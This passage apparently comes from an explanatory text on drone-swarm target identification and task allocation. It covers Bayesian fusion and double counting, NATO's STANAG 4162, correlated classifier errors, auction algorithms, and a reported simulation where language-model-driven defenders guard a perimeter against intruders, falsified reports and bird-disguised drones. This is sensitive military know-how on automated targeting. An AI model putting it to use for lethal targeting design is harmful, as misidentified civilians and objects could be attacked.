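The software then weighs each report by its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the sensor gives that report for hostile objects divided by the rate for other objects. The classifier in the earlier example flags 90 per cent of hostile objects and 10 per cent of the rest, so a flag has a ratio of 9. In fog the same classifier might flag 60 per cent of hostile objects and 30 per cent of the rest, which would lower the ratio to 2. A report of "not hostile" also counts, and in clear weather its ratio is 10 per cent divided by 90 per cent, or 1/9.

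To update the shared estimate, the software multiplies. Odds are the probability that the object is hostile divided by the probability that it isn't, and in this form Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Where one object in ten is hostile, the odds start at 1 to 9. Each independent flag multiplies them by 9:

| Independent reports of "hostile" | Odds | Probability that the object is hostile |
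|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 4 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |

Four drones with a mediocre classifier can therefore pass the 99 per cent threshold that applies when attacking a friend is 99 times as bad as missing an enemy. A report of "not hostile" cancels one report of "hostile", so three "hostile" reports and one "not hostile" report leave the probability that the target is hostile at 90 per cent. "Independent" here means that, once we know what the object really is, an error by one machine does not make an error by another more likely.

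Finally, the machine can pass on a bare label, its current probability, or the original report with a note of where it came from.

### One sighting counted four times

Suppose drone A flags a bus as hostile and radios this to drones B, C, D and E, none of which can see the bus. B, C and D each add A's report to their own estimates and send the result to E as their own assessment. E now has one message directly from A and three that repeat it. If E's software treats all four as independent, it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 9 four times, gets 729 to 1, and passes the 99 per cent threshold. The single flag from A's camera supports a probability of only 50 per cent. Apart from an ordinary mistake by the classifier, every component has worked as built.

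Two drones can cause this if they keep exchanging totals and each adds what it receives to its own. Drone A starts with one sighting and drone B with none. A sends its total to B, which then holds one. B sends that back, and A holds two. After the third message B holds three, and after the fourth A holds five. The single sighting has raised A's odds to 6,561 to 1.

A machine may count the same information more than once, a problem engineers call "rumour propagation" or "double counting". *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as data circulating back to its sender and lists it among the key challenges of fusing data without a central computer. Mesh networks are prone to it because one report can arrive by several paths.

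The exact remedy divides out whatever two estimates have in common. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* gives the rule for probability distributions, and for a simple choice between hostile and not hostile it becomes

combined odds = odds of A × odds of B / odds from shared information

If A and B each flag the object independently, both hold odds of 1 to 1 and share only the starting odds of 1 to 9. The formula gives 1 × 1 / (1/9) = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is the correct probability of 90 per cent. If B merely repeats A's flag, the shared information already gives odds of 1 to 1, so the formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

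To apply the formula, the machines must track which information they have in common. They can label every report with the machine, the sensor and the time, and keep a list of the reports they have already counted. This makes messages longer and uses more memory. If 60 drones each report on 40 objects once a second, the lists grow by 144,000 entries a minute, and a drone that rejoins after a break in the network has to catch up on the entries it missed. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) describes tracking and removing common information as usually computationally heavy. Identifiers also don't reveal near-repeats. Two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart have different identifiers but show almost the same picture, so an error in classifying one will probably recur in the other.

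### Fusion that allows for unknown overlap

When nobody can trace what two estimates share, engineers use conservative fusion, which avoids claiming more certainty than the inputs would support if they overlapped heavily. The standard method for positions and speeds is covariance intersection. Covariance describes how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors in different quantities go together. For a single quantity, with V for the variance (the square of the typical error), the rule is

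1/V = w/V_A + (1 − w)/V_B

*Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) explains that the software picks the weight w, between 0 and 1, that leaves the least uncertainty. If the estimates were independent, the software would add 1/V_A and 1/V_B without weights. Because the two weights, w and 1 − w, add up to 1, the same estimate received twice counts only once.

If two drones each locate a truck to within 10 metres, ordinary fusion cuts the error to about 7 metres, while covariance intersection leaves it at 10. The loss is smaller when the drones provide different information. If one is accurate to 1 metre east to west and 10 metres north to south, and the other is the reverse, covariance intersection gives an error of about 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with 1 metre if the software could safely assume their errors were independent.

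According to *Cooperative Robot Localization Using Event-triggered Estimation* (2018), the method prevents double counting in any network layout, although new information takes time to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Funk and colleagues object that the result is often too cautious. Their version uses several weights instead of one, so it can take advantage of errors known to be independent and discount only the rest.

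The counterpart for probabilities is the geometric mean, also called Chernoff fusion. For two categories it is

combined odds = (odds of A)^w × (odds of B)^(1 − w)

In the bus example, all four messages carry odds of 1 to 1, so any weighted geometric mean of them is also 1 to 1, and E's estimate stays at the correct 50 per cent. But it would also stay at 50 per cent if four drones had each seen the object for themselves, when the correct estimate would be 99.9 per cent. With only two categories, this rule never makes the group more confident than its most confident member.

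With more than two categories, equal weighting can give a category a higher probability than any single drone gave it. Suppose one drone gives "truck" and "tank" 49 per cent each and "bus" 2 per cent, while another gives "truck" and "bus" 49 per cent each and "tank" 2 per cent. Equal weighting raises "truck" to 71 per cent because each drone has nearly ruled out a different alternative. Full multiplication, assuming independence and equal starting odds, would give 92 per cent.

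*On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) cites a proof that geometric averaging increases entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and proposes a less familiar rule based on the harmonic mean. Koliander and El-Laham (2022) point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that no method is universally accepted, which is why such alternatives keep appearing. A cautious rule makes too little use of good evidence and may let an enemy escape, while a bold one may mistake repeated information for new evidence and treat it as grounds for an attack.

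### Agreement by repeated averaging

Average consensus can count each sighting once without a list of every report. Each machine holds a number and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' numbers until all of them hold the average of the starting values. To judge identity, the machines can use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as their number, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios. In the running example, with logarithms to base 9, a drone that has flagged the object starts at 1 and a drone that hasn't seen it starts at 0.

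In an example with four drones in a ring, each drone can reach two neighbours. Each drone's new value is half its own current value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Only drone A has seen the object.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Many | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

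Each drone multiplies its final average of 0.25 by the number of drones, four, and gets 1, which represents one sighting and a probability of 50 per cent. If all four had flagged the object independently, the average would have been 1 and the total 4, giving a probability of 99.9 per cent. The number of messages does not affect either result.

The method needs several rounds of messages, a correct count of the drones, and equal weights between each pair of drones that exchange values. If a message gets through in only one direction, the total becomes wrong. If the network splits, each part computes an average of only its own members' values. *Decentralized State Estimation via a Hybrid of Consensus and Covariance intersection* (2016) addresses networks that change shape and sometimes split. It uses consensus for uncorrelated information and covariance intersection for information that may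 overlap, and reports better estimates than covariance intersection alone.

The methods compare as follows in the running example:

| Method | One sighting, counted four times | Four independent sightings | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every message | 99.9% | 99.9% | Treats repeats as new evidence |
| Record the source of each report | 50% | 99.9% | Memory, bandwidth and computing |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 50% | Discards most of the benefit of extra sightings |
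| Average consensus | 50% | 99.9% | Several rounds over a reliable network |

### NATO's standard for combining identification data

NATO has a standard for this kind of fusion, STANAG 4162, whose title is "Identification Data Combining Process". Two engineers' papers explain much of how it works. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, presented to a NATO symposium in 2000, describe a prototype that followed a draft of the standard in a German air-defence control centre. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, a 2018 conference paper from Airbus Defence and Space, extends the process to ships and ground targets. In outline:

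1. The software matches a sensor's output to a track, or opens a new track if none fits.
2. It looks up how probable that output is for each type of object the sensor can tell apart. The resulting list is a likelihood vector.
3. It multiplies the vectors from sources of the same type, then translates the result into common categories such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each either civil or military.
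4. It checks for contradictions, for example one source making a category very likely and another making it very unlikely, and shows them to the operator.
5. It multiplies the vectors from all the source types and applies Bayes' rule, using the expected mix of forces in the area as the starting odds.
6. It calculates the expected loss from each possible label and recommends the label with the lowest.

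The last step extends the two-way attack threshold to NATO's longer list of identities. An example with invented loss values shows how it works:

| Label | Loss if the object is neutral | Loss if it is an enemy | Expected loss at 50% hostile | Expected loss at 99.9% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Suspect | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Hostile | 99 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.1 |

The software would recommend "suspect" at 50 per cent and "hostile" at 99.9 per cent. Counting the bus sighting four times would therefore change the label as well as the percentage. Commanders can prepare different loss tables for peace, tension and war.

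The process also assigns a numerical weight to a missing signal. Bodenmüller's example is the Automatic Identification System, the radio beacon that ships use to identify themselves. "Not received" is an output with its own row of probabilities, because a ship may have no beacon or have switched it off. A missing IFF reply can be treated the same way. If 1 per cent of friendly transponders fail and no enemy can reply, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 100, meaning it multiplies the odds that the target is an enemy by 100. That is still far too little to identify a target as an enemy where friends outnumber enemies by thousands to one, as they did over Iraq.

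Both papers favor sending likelihood vectors between units over sending finished labels. Data links such as Link 16 carry the final identity, so the receiver cannot assess the evidence behind it, as Bodenmüller notes. Sending the evidence doesn't have to take much bandwidth, because each possible output corresponds to a vector agreed in advance, and a unit can send a short reference to that vector.

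The weak point is still the assumption that the reports are conditionally independent, which Stroscher and Schneider use to justify the multiplication. NATO's *STANAG 4162* (2009) includes a chapter called "Fusion options regarding dependencies", so its drafters knew that the assumption could fail, but neither paper explains those options. A newer edition has since replaced the 2009 one. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes another naval system, Horizon, which has a separate rule for combining dependent evidence and can automatically discount sources.

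For a radar that repeatedly reports the same moving vehicle, Bodenmüller suggests that the Airbus extension average the successive classification probabilities, so that repeated looks don't drive up confidence as multiplication would. For camera recognition, the system feeds the software's probabilities directly into the fusion, which is riskier because those probabilities may not match real frequencies. A classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and buses also has that mix built into its output, so the fusion can count the starting odds twice.

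Neither paper gives an error rate. Stroscher and Schneider report that imprecise starting data caused no operational problem with known sensors, but warn that live data behaved differently than the specifications suggested. Bodenmüller says that military restrictions prevented the results from being published and that the system met its operators' expectations. Both papers describe command systems that advise a person. The papers are better evidence that the design is practical than that it would label targets correctly on a group of small drones.

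### Voting and shared mistakes

Voting is simpler: each machine casts one vote and the group adopts the majority's label. If eleven classifiers are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the chance that at least six are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k classifiers out of eleven. The sum is about 98.8 per cent. Three such classifiers reach 89.6 per cent and five reach 94.2. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect for human juries in 1785.

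A vote needs no likelihood ratios or starting odds, and one machine with an extremely confident score can't outweigh the others. But it discards information that matters when hostile objects are rare. If eleven of the 90 per cent classifiers from the running example split six to five for "hostile", five votes on each side cancel, and the remaining vote raises the probability that the object is hostile to only 50 per cent. If they split seven to four, the probability is 98.8 per cent. A simple majority rule would label the object hostile in both cases.

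The larger danger is that the drones voting on a target may all run the same recognition model. Suppose eleven drones do, and in one scene out of ten every copy misidentifies the target, perhaps because of an unfamiliar cage on a vehicle's roof. The majority is wrong in all of those scenes, so the group can't exceed 90 per cent accuracy however many drones join it. If each copy is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, the majority vote of eleven is right just under 90 per cent of the time. Its error rate is about 10 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent if all the drones' errors were independent.

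An operator cannot detect this from the vote, because all eleven classifiers agree in the scenes that fool them all. Eleven independent classifiers would all be wrong about once in 49 million scenes, so an operator who assumed independence would treat the unanimous vote as almost certainly correct.

Multiplying odds has the same limit. If every copy wrongly flags the same one neutral object in a hundred, unanimous flags are at most 100 times as likely for a hostile object as for a neutral one. If the starting odds that the object is hostile are 1 to 9, unanimous flags justify a probability of at most about 92 per cent. To justify 99 per cent, the shared failure would have to affect fewer than one neutral object in 891.

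### Experiments on collective perception

Roboticists use a task called collective perception to study how groups of robots judge their surroundings. Small robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and must agree which colour covers more of it. No robot sees the whole floor. In *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (2023), a group of 20 simulated robots covers about 2 per cent of the arena. Each robot samples the colour beneath it for a random period averaging 10 seconds, then broadcasts its opinion and listens to others. Under the voter model, it copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, and under the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion nearby.

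Valentini and colleagues compared these two rules on 100 coin-sized robots in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (2016) and found that the majority rule was faster but less accurate. Bayesian methods tend to be slower but more accurate. According to *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022), one such method offers probabilistic guarantees on the accuracy of the final decision but takes longer to reach it. Drones looking at vehicles normally sense them imperfectly, but the same paper notes that earlier studies mostly assumed accurate sensors. It claims to be the first to study this kind of choice in a swarm where every robot's sensing is imperfect.

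*Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Robots for Surface Inspection* (2024) compared three ways for robots to share information as they detect vibrating tiles. With no feedback, robots share what they observe. With positive feedback, they start to share their conclusions instead, and with "soft" feedback they make this change more gradually. After 100 simulated runs, the researchers ran ten trials with real robots on a surface where 48 per cent counted as vibrating, close to an even split. Soft feedback was faster than both alternatives and equally accurate.

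This kind of feedback resembles deliberate double counting. When robots broadcast their conclusions, the group counts early evidence again and decides sooner. That trade-off is reasonable for inspecting a surface, where a mistake does little harm. Ten trials are also too few to reveal rare failures. A swarm that decided wrongly one time in twenty would still have about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

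*Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) reviews earlier findings that decisions are less accurate when robots take samples close together and more accurate when they wait longer between observations. A robot that samples the same tile twice learns little the second time, as does a drone that classifies two successive video frames.

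*Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 runs of a simulation in which 15 drones searched for moving targets in a square 100 metres on each side. Drones that combined information through regional and central layers found targets faster and more often than drones relying on their own sensors. The simulation tested searching, so it didn't measure how often the group would mistake one kind of target for another. The tile experiments do measure correct decisions, but their robots choose between two answers about a floor that is stationary and in plain view.

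### When another view adds independent evidence

Viewing a target from another angle helps when the error depends on the angle. A shadow that makes a tractor look like a tank from the south may not be visible from the north, and a red cross may be visible to a drone overhead but not to one flying low. A new angle helps much less if the model wasn't trained on that type of tractor, because the model has the same gap in its training at every angle. Waiting can also help if the view changes, as when a truck turns or leaves smoke, but a parked truck in steady light looks nearly the same a minute later.

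Different types of sensors are usually less likely to fail in the same way than several cameras are. Fog blinds an ordinary camera but affects many radars far less, and a radio receiver doesn't depend on a vehicle's shape. But errors can still arise when software combines the sensors' data. If it matches a tank's radar echo to the camera image of a nearby bus, the combined label will be wrong even if both readings are accurate. Machines from different manufacturers or armies can also make the same mistakes. Their models may share the same gaps if they were trained on pooled images, such as those that British, American and Australian troops shared in 2026.

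Testers can measure how often two classifiers make the same mistakes by running both on the same scenes with known answers. Suppose each wrongly flags 10 per cent of neutral objects. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same neutral object 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the test instead finds that both flag 5 per cent of neutral objects and 81 per cent of hostile ones. Two flags together then have a likelihood ratio of 81/5, or about 16, compared with 81 if the errors were independent. In the running example, they raise the probability that the object is hostile to 64 per cent instead of 90. Testers would have to repeat the measurement in snow and smoke, and with vehicles that neither model has seen before.

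## How a swarm divides up targets and tasks

Once a swarm has labelled the objects around it, it has to decide which robot does what, including which object each one pursues. Engineers call this task allocation.

### The assignment problem

In the simplest version, each robot takes one task and each task needs one robot. Every pairing has a cost, such as the minutes the robot needs to reach its target. With c_ij as the cost of giving task j to robot i, and x_ij equal to 1 if that pairing is chosen and 0 if not, the problem is to

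minimise Σ c_ij × x_ij

while giving every robot exactly one task and every task exactly one robot. A case with two defenders and two intruders already shows why this is hard to do piecemeal:

| | Time to intruder X | Time to intruder Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Defender B | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

If each defender acts alone and pursues the intruder it can reach soonest, both choose X and nobody pursues Y. A greedy rule prevents this by fixing the pairing with the shortest travel time first, then the shortest of those that remain. It sends A to X in 2 minutes and B to Y in 9, a total of 11. The best assignment sends A to Y and B to X in 3 minutes each, a total of 6. The greedy rule misses this assignment because it doesn't account for how much longer each defender would take to reach its second choice, which is one minute for A and six for B.

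The lowest total is not always the right aim. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, distinguish MinSum, which minimises the team's total travel, from MinMax, which minimises the longest route of any one robot. In the example above, the same assignment is best on both measures. But suppose A needs 1 minute to reach X and 4 to reach Y, while B needs 4 for X and 6 for Y. Sending A to X and B to Y gives the lower total (7 minutes against 8), but the last interception comes after 6 minutes instead of 4. A force guarding a base would probably care more about that delay than about fuel.

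If each robot gets one task, two robots can divide two tasks in only two ways, but ten robots can divide ten tasks in 3.6 million ways, and twenty can divide twenty in about 2.4 × 10^18. The Hungarian algorithm, which the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without trying them all. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of robots, so doubling the group multiplies the steps by about eight, and a computer can still easily handle a few dozen drones.

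A swarm lacks a complete and current table of travel times. In some methods, every robot rebuilds the table from messages and calculates all the assignments for itself, which works as long as the copies match. Suppose robot B's copy wrongly shows that robot A needs 10 minutes to reach target Y. A has the correct table and heads for Y. B finds that sending A to X and itself to Y would take 2 + 9 = 11 minutes in total, while the reverse would take 10 + 3 = 13, so it also heads for Y. Neither robot goes to X, although each solved the problem correctly using its own table.

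### How a consensus-based auction works

Auctions avoid the need for a full table. The best known is the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009. In the version that Lott and Honary tested, each robot keeps a record of the highest bid it knows of for each target and who made it. The robots then go through four steps:

1. **Bid.** Each robot calculates a bid for every target, with a higher bid for a shorter trip. It claims the target for which its own bid is best, leaving out any target on which someone has already bid more.
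2. **Exchange.** It sends its neighbours the entries in its record that have changed. They pass these on, so a bid can reach robots beyond the bidder's radio range.
3. **Yield.** A robot that learns of a higher bid for its target gives the target up. A fixed rule settles ties.
4. **Repeat.** A robot without a target bids again, until the records stop changing.

In the example, A and B both claim X at first. After one exchange, B receives A's bid of 2 minutes, gives up X and bids for Y, which has no other bidder. A is then assigned to X and B to Y, which is the greedy answer of 11 minutes. Because A bid only for X, B has no information that A could have reached Y almost as quickly.

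The auction can fall short of the best plan with other numbers too. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), a survey of vehicle coordination, cites an analysis showing that CBAA gives the same solution as some central greedy procedures and reaches at least 50 per cent of the best possible result. This kind of guarantee applies to scores that are being maximized and is much less informative about times. If B's time to Y rises from 9 minutes to 99, and each pairing scores 100 minus its minutes, the auction's plan earns 98 + 1 = 99 points. The best possible plan earns 97 + 97 = 194, so the auction reaches 51 per cent, just inside the guarantee, but its plan takes 101 minutes instead of 6.

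The other guarantee, that no two robots end up with the same target, depends on messages getting through. If four drones form a chain, a bid needs three rounds to travel from one end to the other, and until it arrives two drones may be chasing the same object. If the network splits, each part holds its own auction and may choose its own winner for the same target. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) proves that a related auction always finishes in at most as many steps as there are robots, but this does not prevent duplicate choices. In the paper's worked example, two robots that cannot talk directly both choose the same task, each expecting the whole reward.

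When targets outnumber robots, each robot needs a route with several stops. In the bundle version of the auction, robots bid on tasks in sequence, basing each bid on the extra travel the task adds. *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-TemporalMulti-Task Allocation* (2020) applies this to drones guarding closed airspace. Losing one task can invalidate a robot's bids on others. If a drone plans to fly to X and then Y, it bases its bid for Y on the distance from X, so that bid no longer holds if another drone wins X. In Lott and Honary's version, the robot then drops the lost target and everything after it, while in the airspace version it drops the whole bundle. In a newer method, robots bid for clusters of neighbouring tasks, so one transfer settles which robot gets a whole cluster. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*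 (2026) reports that this method came closer to the optimum than the bundle auction, needed fewer rounds, and stayed above roughly 90 per cent of the optimum in every configuration tested.

Lott and Honary compared six decentralised methods by simulating four robots that had to visit ten known targets on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. They used 500 layouts and 25 communication conditions, including random message losses, bursts of losses and signals that faded with distance. No method was best on every measure. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a stock of complete team plans and improves them by trial and selection, did best at keeping the longest route of any robot short, with an average of 24.49 steps over the impaired conditions. A method based on the Hungarian algorithm came within 0.3 of a step and sent the fewest messages. With perfect communication, it planned in about 5 milliseconds, while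 the genetic algorithm took 1.3 seconds. When the robots had to settle the whole plan before moving, the Hungarian method stayed stable under every condition, but the bundle auction, another of the six methods, did not. The targets stood still and nobody opposed the robots, so the ranking may not hold against intruders that move and dodge.

### Central planners and learned policies

A central planner that has every report can find the best assignment of tasks, but each task then depends on two working links, one for the report and one for the order. In a decentralised swarm, a robot can act on what it sees without waiting for either message, but the swarm's plans are weaker and the robots' actions may conflict.

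A third approach uses a learned policy, in which a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples or experience, turns each robot's observations directly into actions. Engineers can train the network by imitation. A central solver with complete information works out the best assignment in thousands of simulated cases, and the network learns to reproduce each robot's part from that robot's limited view. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) cites a 2023 system by Lee and colleagues that does this for defenders guarding a perimeter. In reinforcement learning, which needs no solver, the robots try actions in simulation, receive a score for the team's result, and adjust towards actions that raise it. It is hard to tell how much each robot contributed to the score, so designers often let the training software see the whole scene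 even though each robot will later see only its own part.

A trained network can respond in milliseconds and may learn to act sensibly on incomplete information, which an auction's fixed bid formula doesn't do. But nothing in the network ensures that two robots choose different targets. Its skill also comes from the situations in its training, so an opponent who behaves differently from the simulated ones may expose gaps that nobody knew about, while an auction's rules are short enough to inspect.

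Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, also learn from data, but mostly from text and without practising the particular task. Earlier attempts to run robot teams with them had mixed results. In one comparison that Ullah and colleagues cite, robots that reached agreement through rounds of debate had the lowest success rate of four designs, below a central planner. The robots in that comparison cooperated and faced no opponent.

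### Language models defending a perimeter

Ullah and colleagues tested such teams in a simulation. Four defenders guarded a small region near one corner of a square arena, while two or four intruders started about 90 units away near the opposite corner. If one unit represents 10 metres, the arena is a kilometre across and the aircraft fly at up to 20 metres a second along each axis. A defender saw opponents only inside a 60-degree cone reaching 35 units. A defender that came within 0.4 units of an intruder destroyed it but was disabled itself. A breach occurred if an intruder entered the region within 40 seconds.

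Every aircraft on both sides consulted the same inexpensive model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, once a second. The model chose tasks such as pursuing an intruder, holding a station or scouting. Conventional control software then did the flying, with corrections every tenth of a second. The defenders came in three kinds:

- In the auction team, each defender scored its possible tasks with a formula that subtracts costs such as travel from a task's value, and its model could adjust the scores within narrow limits. The scores then went into a CBAA auction that restarted every second.
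- In the commander team, the model aboard one defender assigned a task to all four.
- In the independent team, each defender scored tasks as in the auction team but simply took its own favourite.

Each team played from 30 starting configurations, against both numbers of intruders and under five network conditions, which makes 900 episodes. Over the four conditions without falsified reports, the breach rates were:

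| Team | Two intruders | Four intruders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 7% | 23% | 15% |
| Commander | 10% | 53% | 32% |
| Independent | 3% | 54% | 29% |

The commander team's overall rate was 17 percentage points above the auction team's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of plausible true differences, given the data) of 9 to 24 points. The independent team's rate was 14 points above the auction team's, with an interval of 6 to 22. Almost all of the difference came from episodes with four intruders, where the four defenders are likely to leave one intruder unpursued whenever two of them chase the same one. With only two intruders, there are enough defenders for two to chase each, and the independent team did at least as well as the others.

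Without the auction, defenders often chose the same task. The scoring formula gives chasing any known intruder a starting value of 1.2 and holding a station at most 0.55, so several defenders tend to prefer the same chase. On the undisturbed network, two or more independent defenders had committed to the same task in 1,288 of 1,896 checks (68 per cent), compared with none of 2,035 checks for the auction team. Across the four conditions, known intruders went unpursued 42 per cent of the time against the independent team and 13 per cent against the auction team.

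The commander team rarely duplicated work and left known intruders alone only 14 per cent of the time, but it was weak at finding them. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks its model assigned were for scouting, and it otherwise kept idle defenders at their stations. Intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of their time, compared with 41 per cent against the auction team.

That failure seems to come from the model as much as from central control. When Ullah and colleagues gave the commander a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes on the undisturbed network. With the cheap model, intruders had got through in 15 episodes against the commander and 9 against the auction team. So the experiment is stronger evidence that an auction beats a weak commander than that auctions beat central planning in general. The stronger commander was not tested with lost messages or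 short radio range, the conditions in which the cheap one did worst.

### What a damaged network did to each team

The team ran the same starting positions again with four kinds of interference. Random loss deleted 30 per cent of the exchanges between defenders. Burst loss deleted the same share on average, but in runs. In the third condition one captured defender falsified its reports, moving an intruder's position by 10 units. In the last, radios reached only 15 units, so defenders had to relay messages. The table gives the change in breach rate from the undisturbed network, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

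| Condition | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss | −2 (−16 to +13) | +2 (−13 to +17) | +2 (−11 to +14) |
| Burst loss | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| Falsified reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Limited radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

Random loss does little harm because the defenders repeat their messages ten times a second. At a 30% loss rate, the chance that ten exchanges in a row fail is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But a burst of losses can block a link for long enough to do harm.

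The pattern favours the auction team, but the intervals are wide and only one of the twelve excludes zero. If there were no real effects, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result almost half the time. The direct comparison under limited range is better evidence. The commander team's breach rate rose by 20 points more than the auction team's, with an interval of 2 to 38.

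When communication range was limited, defenders received only 61 per cent of the commander's orders that would have changed their tasks. The auction team was less well connected than the commander team because its members spread out to scout. All its active defenders were in contact in 14 per cent of communication rounds, compared with 61 per cent for the commander team. Doubled commitments returned, appearing in 27 per cent of checks, but a defender cut off from the others could still act on its own bids. This was easier in the simulation than it would be in reality, because every defender always knew exactly where its teammates were, even with no link to them.

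The commander accepted at least one falsified position report in 55 of 60 episodes, and intruders got through in 22. With the stronger model as commander, intruders got through in only 4, a rate 30 percentage points lower (interval 18 to 42). The same model let intruders through in 8 episodes when all reports were honest. The lower count with false reports is unlikely to be an effect of the lies, so it gives an idea of how much these counts vary by chance. The auction did not include fault-tolerant agreement, which tries to reach a sound decision despite false reports.

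### How much the model should decide

In the main experiment, the auction team's models had little authority. They could pick one of four preset scoring profiles, give each intruder a low, medium or high priority, and mark up to three preferred tasks. None of these choices could remove a known intruder from the list. Ullah and colleagues then let each model directly set the 12 weights in the scoring formula and multiply the value of pursuing each intruder by any number from 0 to 2.

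With the cheap model, the breach rate rose by 38 points (interval 30 to 45), from 15 to 53 per cent. Once one intruder had been detected, the model typically assigned more value to chasing and less to scouting and watching the approaches. Defenders therefore concentrated on the intruders they had found and missed others, and the share of time that intruders went unseen rose from 41 to 53 per cent. The auction still prevented most clashes, but it was assigning the wrong tasks.

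GPT-6.1 Sol performed much better with the same freedom. Against four intruders on the undisturbed network, it allowed 7 breaches in 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the cheap model. But the cheap model also allowed only 7 under tight limits, so on this measure the extra authority brought no improvement over a good fixed formula. The team added the comparison of high and low authority after seeing some outcomes, so it is exploratory, though selection alone is unlikely to explain an effect of 38 points.

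### Birds, civilian drones and disguised intruders

After tests with only intruders in the arena, Ullah and colleagues added one bird and two civilian drones to the four intruders in each episode. They gave the defenders' models a picture of each object along with the text. A defender that hit a harmless object was eliminated. The stronger model, tested both as commander and in an auction team with high authority, lost no defenders this way. The three teams with the cheap model ran five episodes each and lost 12 defenders in total, 11 of them by hitting civilian drones.

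Then the researchers replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. The flight paths stayed the same, and mechanical parts were visible in the pictures. In a last version they added one sentence to the prompt, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. For the stronger model the results were:

| | Ordinary pictures | Disguised | Disguised, with warning |
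|---|---|---|---|
| **Auction team, high authority** | | | |
| Intruders dropped from pursuit | 1% | 59% | 0% |
| Real birds dropped from pursuit | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Civilian drones dropped from pursuit | 91% | 72% | 33% |
| Intruders destroyed, of 20 | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| **Commander team** | | | |
| Intruders dropped from pursuit | 16% | 61% | 25% |
| Real birds dropped from pursuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
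| Civilian drones dropped from pursuit | 99% | 77% | 93% |
| Intruders destroyed, of 20 | 14 | 2 | 14 |

The model that had been best at sparing birds was badly misled by the false ones. It could have used velocity, which the text gave for each object, because the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the simulation could. Depending on the team, between 10 and 56 per cent of these fast intruders still lost their pursuers or dropped in priority. An auction does not protect against this, because it only settles which defender pursues an object, and no defender bids on an object that every defender's model has classified as harmless.

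The warning restored most of the defence. The auction team no longer dropped any intruders, but it also stopped ruling out most real birds and civilian drones, as the rows for harmless objects show. It lost no defenders to them in these five episodes, perhaps because the real intruders still attracted higher bids. Over a city, a system that no longer ruled out two-thirds of the civilian drones it saw would be alarming. Given the same warning, the commander was much better at telling harmless objects from intruders. With the cheap model the warning gave no consistent benefit. Its low-authority auction team gave a low priority to 56 per cent of the disguised intruders, up from 44, and lost 11 defenders to birds and civilian drones instead of 5.

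These image tests used only five starting configurations, and Ullah and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them, which makes odd results hard to interpret. For example, the cheap model with high authority let intruders through in all five matching episodes without birds or pictures, but in only one of the five with them. The pictures were also reference photographs of single objects, which are far clearer than a few pixels from a moving camera.

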